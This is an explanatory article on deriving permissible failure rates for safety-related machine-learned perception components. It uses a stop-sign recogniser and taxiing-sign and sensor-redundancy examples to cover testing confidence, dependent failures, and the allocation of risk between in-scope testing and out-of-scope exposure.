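# Deriving the failure rate a safety-related perception model must show in testing when it will sometimes be used outside its intended scope

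## The problem and the running example

A perception component is software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, for example by detecting a stop sign in a camera image. Engineers now usually build its core with machine learning, fitting a model to many labelled images rather than writing rules for what a stop sign looks like. If the component is part of a safety function, one whose failure can hurt people, someone must show before release that it fails rarely enough. Testers usually do this by running the component on images not used in training, counting the harmful errors, and comparing the error rate with a permissible maximum.

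That comparison leaves out use outside the intended scope. The test images come from the conditions the makers specified for the component, but vehicles sometimes leave those conditions by crossing borders, and streets change over the years. Some of the failures that the overall target permits will therefore happen in untested conditions, which leaves fewer for the tested ones. The component has to fail less often in the test than the overall target suggests, and working out how much less often takes both arithmetic and judgement.

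*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for this calculation and illustrates it with a deliberately simple case, a stop-sign recogniser.

### The stop-sign recogniser

In the example, the safety function must stop a vehicle at intersections that have a stop sign. The perception component receives an image and outputs whether it contains a stop sign. Its *intended scope*, the conditions of use for which its makers specify and test it, is public streets in Germany. Kläs and colleagues call this the "target application scope", and for vehicles, engineers more often call it the operational design domain.

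The recogniser can make two kinds of error. It can report a stop sign where there is none, so that the vehicle stops unnecessarily. This might cause harm if a lorry is close behind, but the example ignores this kind of error. The recogniser can also miss a sign that is there, and the vehicle may then drive across the intersection without stopping. A *safety-related failure* is a wrong output of a kind that can lead to harm, which in this example means a missed stop sign. The test therefore needs only images that contain a stop sign.

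The target limits *unflagged* failures, in which the component misses a sign and gives no warning. A missed sign does not count against the target if the component marks its output as doubtful, because the rest of the vehicle can then slow down or ask the driver to take over. Not all unflagged failures end in a crash, since the vehicle may have other sources of information.

Kläs and colleagues set the target, p*, at 0.002 per *demand*, where a demand is one occasion on which the safety function needs a correct output. For a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, a demand is an emergency, and a year may pass between one and the next. For the recogniser, a demand is one image of a stop sign, so the target permits two unflagged misses per thousand such images. Demands are counted per image, not per kilometre, so a motorway without stop signs produces none. Letting one image stand for one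 encounter with a sign is a simplification, because a real vehicle films the same sign many times as it approaches.

The example also sets a confidence level, CL, of 0.9999. A test only samples the component's behaviour, so the observed failure rate can be lower than the true one. Suppose the recogniser misses 2 signs in a test of 1,000 images. The observed rate is 0.002, but a recogniser with a true rate of 0.004 would miss 2 or fewer in almost one in four such tests. Testers therefore use the test results to compute an *upper confidence bound*, a value that would fall below the true rate in at most a stated share of repeated tests. At a confidence level of 0.9999, that share is one in 10,000. The bound, rather than the observed rate, has to stay within the limit. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) explains that the bound is one-sided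 because the user wants to know how sure one can be that the failure probability lies below some value, not how sure one can be that it lies above another.

### Why a German test leaves France open

A test result carries over from tested images to untested ones because both come from the same population. If the testers choose images to represent German streets, the miss rate on those images is a fair estimate of the miss rate on all German streets. That sample could not have included an image from a street in Strasbourg, or one of a German stop sign in a design that the authorities will introduce in five years.

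*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) illustrates the point with a company that makes coins for tossing and tests them indoors, in summer, during business hours. A customer wants to toss them outside a bar in winter, in the wind. The company can argue that the hour of the day makes no difference to a coin. But it has no results for tosses in the wind, and it can promise only that customers who toss under the tested conditions will get the tested behaviour.

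The recogniser may well do fine in France because French stop signs look much like German ones, but the German test does not measure its failure rate there. Signs that look alike to a person may also not look alike to a model. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) examines what happens when a model moves to another country and when a sign receives a slightly different design. A person who knows only Austrian signs understands the German ones at first sight, and the paper's experiments test whether a neural network does too. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* that models from one region often do markedly worse in another, even on signs that nominally belong to the same category. They attribute this to differences in sign design and surroundings.

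### Outside the scope, unlike the training data, or merely rare

Three properties of an input are easy to run together here, and the calculation treats them differently.

Whether a demand lies outside the intended scope depends only on the specification. The makers wrote "public streets in Germany", so a street in Strasbourg is outside the scope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a vehicle built for the European market.

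An input can also be "out-of-distribution", meaning statistically unlike the training data. Whether it is depends on how the developers collected their images. If they photographed only by day, a German street at night is out-of-distribution but still within the scope.

A stop sign half covered by snow on a German street may be neither of these. Such signs are rare on the road, but the developers may have deliberately collected hundreds of pictures of them. Rare cases do often have little training data, and Hodge and colleagues mention a rare sign that the model fails to learn because only a few training images show it.

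A model's training data can also include inputs outside its intended scope. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) specified the scope of a system that helps aircraft to land, then checked a public collection of 12,212 synthetic training images of runways against it. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, were in scope. Had they trained a model on the whole collection, more than a third of its training data would have been out of scope, and a new input could have been out of scope yet similar to the training data.

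The distinction matters because a test sample that represents German streets already includes night scenes and snow-covered signs in the proportions in which drivers meet them. Misses on such images are therefore part of the measured failure rate, and reserving a further share of the target for them would count them twice. Out-of-scope demands need their own share because no test image represents them. If the testers, like the developers, collected images only by day, the measured failure rate is too low. That is a defect in the test data, and treating it as out-of-scope use would correct the wrong quantity.

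### Can software that always gives the same answer have a failure probability?

A neural network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and if that output is wrong once, it is wrong every time (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). It is therefore not obvious what a failure probability of 0.002 could refer to.

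The probability comes from the traffic, because nobody knows which image will come next. Suppose the recogniser misses every stop sign with a low sun directly behind it but misses no other sign, and suppose that one demand in 500 in Germany looks like that. The probability of failure per demand is then 1/500, or 0.002, even though nothing about the software is random. In Pai's general definition, a model's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong.

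The failure probability therefore depends on the environment as well as the software. If the same recogniser is used in a region where a low sun stands behind one stop sign in 100, its failure probability rises to 0.01, even though its code is unchanged. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Littlewood (2015) suggested speaking of "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair". His correspondent, Nick Tudor, had granted that the environment is almost certainly random but insisted that the software is not and therefore has no reliability.

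Much engineering practice supports Tudor's position. A hydraulic valve corrodes and wears out at a rate that engineers can measure across many valves. Software doesn't corrode or wear out, and its faults are *systematic*, meaning that they are introduced during development and present from the first day. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the aviation guideline DO-178C, under which a software development level does not imply any failure rate. Aviation instead requires a more rigorous development process where a failure would do more damage. Kläs and colleagues write that existing safety standards in general set no probabilistic targets for software, for the same reason. This is slightly too sweeping, because IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has an informative annex on existing software with a table of how many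 failure-free demands support each safety level. For failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01 per demand, the band that contains the stop-sign target, the table lists 4,600 failure-free demands at 99% confidence.

Daniels and Tudor support the objection with examples. A program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If its users start it on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. More recently, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) repeats the objection for AI and adds that a measured failure rate does not help find the design fault behind the failures.

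The counter is a real problem for software that keeps state between runs. Ladkin answers that such runs are not repetitions of the same trial, and that a tester has to restore the starting state before each one. An ordinary feedforward image classifier has no such memory, as Pai notes, so the example does not apply to the recogniser's core, though it could apply to surrounding software that tracks a sign from image to image. Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-day example a textbook sampling mistake, since the testers never sampled the dates on which people would use the program. They are right, but as in the French border example, the test also covered one set of conditions and the use went beyond it. That is a reason to quantify the use outside the tested conditions rather than give up on numbers.

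Kläs and colleagues give the more practical reply that standards already set a numerical target for the safety function as a whole, and systematic faults use up part of it whether or not anyone counts them. Careful development removes many faults but never all, and those that remain can become active in operation, so one can estimate the probability that they do. They consider this especially reasonable for machine-learned components, because such components very probably contain residual faults and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults become active. They also want the number accompanied by a second argument, that the makers have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. This partly answers the complaint that a rate does not help to find a fault.

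Pai goes further and treats the model's insufficient performance as an event with a probability in a fault tree, the diagram in which engineers combine component failures into a system failure. His example is a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while they taxi. It looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them show one. If the chance of a miss is at most 0.1 per image and misses are independent, the failure probability is well below the limit of 0.0002 per taxi operation. But successive images show nearly the same scene, so the misses are not independent. If the model misses a sign in all 12 images whenever it misses it in one, the failure probability is 0.1, which is 500 times the limit. Pai concedes the dependence and answers that he assumes independence only to derive the requirements, while the later verification has to use realistic image sequences.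 That is reasonable, but it means that his claim to meet the limit "by construction" holds only under the independence assumption. The definition of the failure probability remains valid, because a sum over inputs does not require independence.

The rest of the objection depends on how strict the target is. Littlewood and Strigini hold that no test before release can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, the order of magnitude required in aviation for the worst failures. But the software-based protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target. The stop-sign target is less strict still, since it allows twice that failure rate.

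### The order of the calculation

The engineer first derives the component's target from the risk that the whole vehicle may pose, then divides it between use inside and outside the intended scope. This division requires an estimate of how often the vehicle will leave the scope. The allowance left for German streets determines how many images the test needs and how many misses it may contain at the chosen confidence. Checks made while driving, such as checking the vehicle's GPS position, can restore part of the allowance, while wrong labels in the test data reduce it. The engineer can combine the estimates and compare the result with 0.002 only after these steps.

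## Obtaining the component's target from the system's risk target

The stop-sign example starts from a target of 0.002 unflagged misses per demand. In a real project, someone has to derive that target from a limit on the harm the whole vehicle may cause. Safety engineers have four established criteria for deciding how much harm is acceptable.

### Criteria for acceptable risk

*Minimum endogenous mortality* ties the limit to the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between 5 and 15. The railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at 0.0002 per person per year, and the usual rule allows a single new system to add at most a twentieth of it, or 0.00001. Road traffic in Germany kills around 2,800 of the country's 84 million people a year, about 0.00003 per person. Today's traffic is therefore at about three times the limit, and a vehicle developer who adopts this criterion gets very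 low permissible failure rates.

The principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (French for "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. The risk target is then the existing system's accident rate. This works when a new train replaces an old one, but it rarely works for machine-learned perception, because developers mostly use machine learning for tasks that no earlier technical system could do.

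A *positive risk balance* instead compares the system with human drivers. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used it for a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. The paper illustrates the method with invented figures of 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours of manual driving. Human drivers then cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At every level of injury, the automated system's rate must be lower than the human rate by a safety factor greater than one. With a factor of two, the limit for severe and fatal injuries combined would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

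A limit based on the human accident rate depends on which accidents the engineers count. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so a fair comparison must leave them out of the human rate too. The limit also depends on where the system drives. If the makers restrict it to easy roads, the comparison is with human drivers on those roads, who crash less often, so the permissible rate is lower.

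The remaining criterion, *as low as reasonably practicable*, does not set a numerical target. It requires developers to keep reducing the risk as long as a further measure would bring a worthwhile reduction at a reasonable cost. Kläs and colleagues want this argument made alongside the numerical one. The two should be kept separate because either can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose the best recogniser anyone can build at a reasonable cost misses one stop sign in 200. Its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, but its miss rate of 0.005 is two and a half times the target, so nobody should release it. Another recogniser may meet the target of 0.002 but fail this criterion because its developers could reasonably have spent another month collecting night-time images, which would have halved its miss rate.

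The two arguments also need different evidence. A final test on images the developers have never used supports the claim that the model meets the numerical limit, while a record of what they tried during development, and why they stopped, supports the claim that they did what was practicable. If the developers also use the final test to improve the model, its images become development data and no longer give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The standard of practicability also rises as technology improves, while the numerical limit can stay the same. The rest of the calculation uses only the numerical limit.

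### What the standards require

For road vehicles, the main standard on this question is ISO 21448. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs although nothing has broken, because the specification overlooked something or a sensor cannot do what the designers expected. A missed stop sign is one example. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) examines what the standard requires of developers who want to make a quantitative safety argument.

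Under ISO 21448, developers set an *acceptance criterion* (the level of risk they regard as reasonable) and *validation targets* (the values they use to argue that they have met the criterion). They must show that the remaining risk is below the criterion and that no known scenario poses an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A low average failure rate does not satisfy the second condition, because a recogniser that misses only one sign in a thousand across Germany might still miss the sign outside one particular school every time.

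The standard names all four criteria above as possible grounds for a numerical limit. But as Putze and colleagues point out, it never requires a number, and developers may evaluate every risk in words alone. For those who do choose a number, an annex shows how to get from a limit on harm to a limit on the vehicle's behaviour:

acceptable rate of harm = rate of the hazardous behaviour × P(dangerous situation) × P(nobody averts the accident) × P(injury of the given severity)

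The developer fills in the left-hand side and the three probabilities, then solves for the rate of the behaviour. Suppose the makers allot 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, out of the vehicle's total allowance, to driving through stop signs. Suppose also that another road user is in the way one time in ten, that nobody brakes or swerves in time in a tenth of those cases, and that a tenth of the resulting collisions injure someone severely. The vehicle can then be allowed to drive through a stop sign at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. These made-up figures will serve for comparison below.

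Putze and colleagues find three faults in the annex's formula. Each probability should be conditional on everything that came before it, but the formula omits some of these conditions. For example, the severity of injuries in a collision depends on why the vehicle failed to stop. A vehicle that detects the sign late has started to brake by the time it hits the other car, while one that never detects it hits at full speed.

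The formula also treats each hazardous behaviour as if it alone led to the harm. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice plates sliding off a lorry, which can injure the people in an automated car if the car follows too closely or swerves badly when the ice falls. If each of these two behaviours is allowed the whole limit, the total can be twice what the criterion permits.

The last fault is assuming that the probabilities are known from field data, when they depend partly on the system itself. A car whose route planner favours motorways will be behind lorries more often than the average car, and one whose planner favours side streets will pass more stop signs.

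They propose listing every known combination of a triggering condition, a hazardous behaviour and a hazardous event, calculating the probability of harm for each with all the conditions in place, and adding up the probabilities. For the recogniser, one entry might be a low sun behind the sign, a vehicle that drives on, and a cyclist crossing. The sum counts overlapping cases more than once, so it is an upper bound on the probability of harm, but only if the list is complete. It leaves out any harm from conditions that nobody thought of.

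Putze and colleagues show that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its central definitions depend on the term, and that it applies acceptance criteria sometimes to harm and sometimes to behaviours or events. A numerical limit is therefore meaningless unless the developer states which event it counts. In the stop-sign example, 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour and 10⁻⁵ stop signs driven through per hour express the same permissible risk.

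*The Quantitative Risk Norm*, by Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), avoids part of the problem with incomplete lists by classifying incidents instead of causes. The vehicle maker first sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths. It then divides all conceivable incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, for example collisions with a pedestrian below and above 10 km/h. For each class of consequence, the contributions of all incident types must add up to less than the maximum. This makes the vehicle-level budget complete by definition, but the developer must still trace each type of incident back to its causes to work out how often the camera may miss a sign.

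Guidance written specifically for machine learning does not fill this gap either. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts the automotive safety standards to AI, assumes that someone has already broken the vehicle-level criterion down into error rates and assigned them to the AI component. In aviation, a March 2024 concept paper from the European regulator EASA proposes tying the performance of learned components to quantitative safety objectives. Pai notes that it does not explain how to derive a performance requirement from such an objective, or which metrics and values are admissible, and he wrote his derivation to supply the missing step.

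### An allocation worked in full

In Pai's system for warning taxiing pilots of "No Entry" signs, a missing warning counts as a "minor" failure, because the pilots look for the signs themselves and the system only backs them up. US aviation guidance permits such failures at a rate of 0.001 per flight hour.

An average flight in the example lasts four hours, which would make the total 0.004 failures per flight. Other parts of the system can also fail, such as the computer that issues the warning, so the learned component's share for missed signs is a tenth of the total, or 0.0004 per flight. Pai takes this share from an earlier study of the same system. An aircraft passes an average of two such signs per flight, so he halves the share to 0.0002. He labels the result "per taxi operation", although dividing by the number of signs gives a limit per sign. The two limits are the same if the aircraft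 taxis twice per flight and passes one sign each time.

The limit applies to the component's final verdict on a sign. Since the component needs 6 detections in 12 images to confirm a sign, it takes 7 misses to lose it. If the model misses the sign in each image with probability m, and the misses are independent, the probability of losing it is

P(7 or more misses in 12) = Σ C(12, k) · mᵏ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12,

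where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches 0.0002 when m is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. The probability of losing the sign is then about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit.

The calculation makes the model's task look easy, because a model that misses one image in ten gives a component that misses only one sign in 20,000. If the designer confirmed a sign after only 5 detections, the same formula would allow the model's miss rate to rise to about 0.17. That change would cause more false alarms, which Pai leaves out of this derivation.

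### Twelve images in little more than a second

All of this depends on the misses being independent, which the geometry of the example makes doubtful. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to take and judge all 12 images.

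Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, describe sensor errors with physical causes that typically last a few seconds, such as a gust of heavy rain, a poorly reflecting object or a low sun that blinds an optical sensor. Because little changes in 1.2 seconds, a cause that spoils the first image will probably spoil the next ones too. They warn that ignoring this can lead to a severe underestimate of how often errors occur in succession. Successive errors are the ones that matter, because a system that waits for several consistent measurements filters out an isolated error.

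If all 12 images fail together, the component exceeds its limit 500-fold, but much weaker dependence between images is enough to violate the requirement. Suppose that the sun is low behind the sign on one approach in a hundred, and that the model then misses the sign in nine images out of ten. On all other approaches, it misses about 9% of the images, and these misses are independent of one another. Its overall miss rate is 0.1, as Pai requires, but the component loses practically every sign with the sun behind it. That is about one sign in a hundred, or 50 times the limit. The component could stay within 0.0002 only if such approaches were rarer than one in 5,000, which can hardly be judged from the average miss rate per image.

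One of Pai's two defences is that random misses lie between the best case, a model that is always right, and the worst case, a model that is always wrong. Pai concludes that any model verified to meet the requirements will also meet the safety objective. This does not follow for the per-image requirement, because the model with the low-sun problem meets that requirement but fails the objective.

His other defence, that he assumes independence only to derive the requirements, is stronger. But those requirements still include the limit of 0.0002 for the component's final verdict, and developers must verify that limit on dependent data too. A test on real approaches that counts unconfirmed signs would reveal the low-sun problem. The safety argument then depends on that test, and the miss rate per image is only a design aid. The test must also be much larger than a requirement of 0.1 suggests.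 Supporting a limit of 0.0002 at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 separate approaches with no unconfirmed signs.

The stop-sign example avoids this difficulty by treating each image as one encounter with a sign. A developer whose vehicle combines several images per sign should set the target and count failures per encounter.

### From signs to hours

Limits on harm are usually set per hour, but a perception test measures failures per demand. Multiplying the failure probability per demand by the number of demands per hour gives the failure rate per hour. If a vehicle passes two stop signs an hour, the target of 0.002 per sign permits 0.004 unflagged misses an hour, or one in 250 hours. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would pass 600 signs, and the recogniser would miss one or two of them without warning.

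The conversion depends on the route. In a district with ten stop signs an hour, the same per-sign target permits 0.02 misses an hour. A developer who starts from a fixed limit per hour must demand a lower failure probability per sign if the vehicle will meet more signs. This is another reason to check that the automated vehicle will use the same roads as human drivers before taking the number of demands from statistics on those drivers.

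IEC 61508 has a separate scale for each unit. It assigns safety functions to four integrity levels:

| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The standard uses the per-demand scale for functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly scale for functions needed more often. The recogniser is needed more often, so the hourly scale applies. Its failure rate of 0.004 per hour is 400 times the upper limit of level 1, the least demanding of the four levels, even though its 0.002 failures per demand would fall into level 2 on the per-demand scale.

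The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor shows how much it matters whether a target is stated per demand or per hour. Its target is one failure in 1,000 demands, which is only twice as strict as the recogniser's target per demand. If the reactor needs the system once a year, however, that is about one failure in nine million hours, some 35,000 times stricter than the recogniser's target per hour.

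That does not make the stop-sign target absurd, because an unflagged miss by the recogniser is not yet a failure of the vehicle. In the made-up calculation above, the vehicle may drive through a stop sign up to 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is also the upper limit of level 1. With the recogniser alone, it would do so 0.004 times per hour. The rest of the vehicle must therefore catch 399 out of every 400 unflagged misses. Gaps in the cross traffic and alert drivers do not count towards this, because they were already counted in getting from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵.

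### When a second source justifies a looser target

For stop signs, the obvious second source is a digital map that records where they stand. If the vehicle stops whenever the camera detects a sign or the map shows one, it drives through a stop sign only when both fail. It will also make more unnecessary stops, since an error in either source can now cause one.

At two signs an hour, the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows the vehicle to drive through 0.000005 of the signs it meets. If the recogniser misses 0.002 of the signs, the map may lack at most one in 400 *of the signs that the recogniser misses*. A map that lacks one in 400 of all signs meets this requirement only if its gaps are statistically independent of the recogniser's misses.

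The recogniser's misses and the map's omissions are probably related. Road workers put up temporary stop signs, sometimes dirty, tilted or half hidden behind a barrier. A camera is more likely than usual to miss such a sign, and the map does not have it yet. Suppose the map lacks one in ten of the signs that the recogniser misses. The vehicle then drives through stop signs 0.0004 times an hour, 40 times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to lower the recogniser's target from 0.002 to 0.00005. The permissible target therefore depends on how often the second source fails *when the first has failed*, and the second source's average failure rate can be badly misleading.

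The same issue arises when a car uses several kinds of sensor. Werling and colleagues consider a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. An automated car in a traffic jam meets this once in 50 hours and always collides if it does not react, and one collision in ten kills someone. They allot 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour to the scenario, so the car may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters. To show this for the car as a whole, testers would need about two million encounters without a failure, which is too many to stage.

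The designers give the car a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the obstacle, so one faulty sensor can neither prevent braking nor cause it. In the example, testers stage the encounter 1,000 times, and the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss probability by adding one to the misses and two to the trials, so the sensor with no misses gets 1/1,002 rather than zero. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the obstacle is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

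A thousand trials have thus produced an estimate that would otherwise take about 100,000, but it is still 22 times the limit for this scenario. Werling and colleagues print the three miss probabilities ten times too low at this point, which makes the vote appear to meet the limit comfortably. With the correct values, each sensor would need around 2,450 trials without a miss to meet the limit. That is still about 800 times fewer than two million, so the case for redundancy holds. These figures are average estimates, and an upper bound at a high confidence level would require more trials.

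The benefit of voting shrinks quickly when the sensors share a weakness. Suppose each of three sensors misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the system takes a majority vote. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails about three times in a million. Suppose instead that all the misses happen in heavy rain, that it rains heavily in one encounter out of a hundred, and that each sensor then misses one obstacle in ten, independently of the others. Each sensor still misses one in 1,000 overall. But two or more miss the obstacle in 2.8% of encounters in heavy rain, so the vote fails 280 times in a million overall, more than 90 times as often as before.

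Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together, but they can still share weaknesses. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

Their remedy is to estimate the miss rates separately for each shared condition, such as rain or dry weather, calculate the vote for each, and then average the results. This works for the conditions that engineers have identified. For the rest, there are general statistical models of joint failure, but these require a value for how strongly the failures depend on each other, and joint failures are so rare that a test yields little evidence for that value. Berk and colleagues conclude that testing redundant sensors separately is feasible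 if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. A developer who wants a looser target for the camera therefore has to show weak dependence in the conditions where the camera fails, which are the conditions with the least data.

A developer who can show this may use a looser failure rate, but that does not by itself permit less rigorous development. ISO 26262, the automotive standard for malfunctions, permits less rigorous development of a redundant channel only if each channel can meet the safety requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues concede that none of their three sensors can, so all three keep the integrity level of the whole function.

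## Dividing the target between in-scope testing and out-of-scope exposure

The target of 0.002 covers every stop sign the vehicle meets, while a German test measures only failures on German streets. The law of total probability connects the two. It states that an overall probability is the average of the probabilities in separate cases, weighted by how often each case occurs. Every demand lies either inside the intended scope or outside it. If q is the share outside, then

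overall failure probability = in-scope rate × (1 − q) + out-of-scope rate × q.

If the makers can guarantee that nobody uses the component outside its scope, q is zero and the in-scope rate alone has to stay below the target. Kläs and colleagues consider that guarantee unjustifiable in most real applications. The equation then contains an out-of-scope rate that nobody has measured, and they set it to 1, which means counting every out-of-scope demand as a failure. With that value, and with the overall probability set to the target p*, the equation gives the required test rate:

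r = (p* − q) / (1 − q).

In the stop-sign example, q is 0.0005, an estimate based on vehicle locations, recorded images and past changes to traffic signs. The required test rate is therefore 0.0015/0.9995, or about 0.0015, and the test's upper confidence bound must not exceed it. Counting signs gives the same result. Among 100,000 stop signs, the target permits 200 unflagged misses. The 50 out-of-scope signs all count as missed, which leaves 150 misses for the other 99,950. Every miss counts as unflagged here because warnings are credited only in a later step.

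### How exposure uses up the target

Dividing by 1 − q changes little when q is small; in the example, it raises the result from 0.0015 to 0.00150075. So r is approximately p* − q, and each additional out-of-scope demand per 10,000 lowers the miss rate permitted in testing by about one per 10,000.

| Out-of-scope exposure q | Required test rate r | Permissible misses on German signs |
|---|---|---|
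| 0 | 0.0020 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 1 in 666 |
| 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1 in 999 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 1 in 1,997 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 1 in 9,981 |
| 0.0020 | 0 | none |

The required rate r falls almost in a straight line as out-of-scope exposure q rises, but each equal increase in q requires a larger proportional cut in misses. An increase in q from 0 to 0.0005 means the recogniser must make a quarter fewer misses, while an increase from 0.0015 to 0.0019 means it must make four fifths fewer. At q = 0.002, out-of-scope demands use up the whole target, and r is zero. Above that, r is negative, so even a recogniser that never missed a German stop sign would fail to meet the target. The practical limit is below 0.002, because no finite test can show that a failure rate is zero.

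A mistake in q also matters more as q approaches the target. Suppose the true exposure is 0.0001 higher than the estimate. If the estimate was 0.0005, the developer should have required an in-scope failure rate about 7% lower. If the estimate was 0.0019, out-of-scope exposure uses up the whole target and leaves no allowance for in-scope failures.

A driver who passes 600 stop signs a year reaches an exposure of 0.002 with only one or two foreign signs. A driver who passes 30 of those 600 signs on a holiday in France has a personal exposure of 0.05, which is 25 times the entire target. The fleet average can be as low as 0.0005 only if such drivers are rare.

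### Is every out-of-scope demand a failure?

The argument for setting the out-of-scope failure rate to 1 is that testing cannot justify a lower one. Kläs and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many inputs outside the scope and no reasonable way to test them representatively. "Everything except German stop signs on public streets" includes villages in Alsace, private car parks and designs that don't exist yet, all in unknown proportions. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that even inside an operational design domain, engineers can never perfectly characterise the input distribution for a system as complex as automated driving. Measured failure rates are therefore always approximations. Outside the domain, engineers often lack even a rough distribution to sample from.

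An assumed out-of-scope failure rate of 1 also needs no evidence, because no failure rate can be higher. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues keep this value when they condense the method into a single formula in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*. In that formula, every out-of-scope demand counts as a failure unless a runtime check recognises it as out of scope.

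However, the premise is false as a description of what recognisers do, since one trained in Germany will detect many French stop signs. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* gives some idea of how much performance a model can lose. It pasted the symbols of 24 warning and prohibition signs into photographs of real signs, then degraded the images with effects such as blur, noise and artificial rain. The test images for the two countries differed only in the symbols. Networks trained on the German symbols misread 1.15% of the German test images, 18% of the Austrian ones, and 23% of images with a new set of symbols proposed for Austria.

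These results suggest an out-of-scope rate of around 0.2, far above the in-scope rate but far below 1. They don't transfer directly to the stop-sign recogniser. None of the 24 signs was a stop sign, whose shape is unique, and the networks classified signs in cropped pictures rather than finding them in street scenes. The images were also deliberately hard, and networks for real vehicles are usually trained on signs from several countries.

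The failure rate averaged 18% but varied widely between signs. The networks still read most of the Austrian signs well, but they recognised the one for lorries with trailers in only 1.13% of cases. An assumed failure rate of 1 is therefore nearly correct for that sign. If it had been the safety-related sign, a developer who used the average would have understated its failure rate by a factor of five.

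A person could not have guessed the results by looking at the signs either. The new Austrian symbols look more like the German ones to people than the current Austrian symbols do, yet the German-trained networks did worse on the new ones. The paper does not explain why, and describes predicting which details of a symbol a network will rely on as hardly possible. This is a good reason to distrust an expert who puts the failure rate in France at 10% because the signs look similar.

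For this calculation, it is better to define the scope by conditions that somebody can check without running the model. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes defining "out-of-distribution" by how the model performs on an input rather than where the input comes from. Defining "out of scope" the same way would also make the premise realistic, since the model could have a failure rate near 1 on inputs selected because it does badly on them. But q would then itself be a failure rate, and the developer could no longer estimate it from vehicle locations.

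The worst-case value is therefore a sensible default, though usually too pessimistic. How much the pessimism matters depends on the exposure, q. At an exposure of 0.00001, it uses up at most one permissible miss in 100,000, which is too little to be worth arguing about. At 0.0019, it determines whether the component can be released at all. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception in automated driving, treats a similar quantity in a similar way. It lets the developer assume that every hazardous misperception ends in a crash as long as the total stays low enough, and look for a tighter bound only if it doesn't.

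### Evidence for a lower out-of-scope rate

If s is the assumed failure rate outside the scope, the required test rate becomes

r = (p* − s × q) / (1 − q).

With s = 0.5 and the same exposure of 0.0005, r is about 0.00175, and the exposure at which the target is used up doubles from 0.002 to 0.004. But 0.5 is no better justified than 0.05 or 0.95. Justifying a single value for everything outside the scope would require a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs, which doesn't exist.

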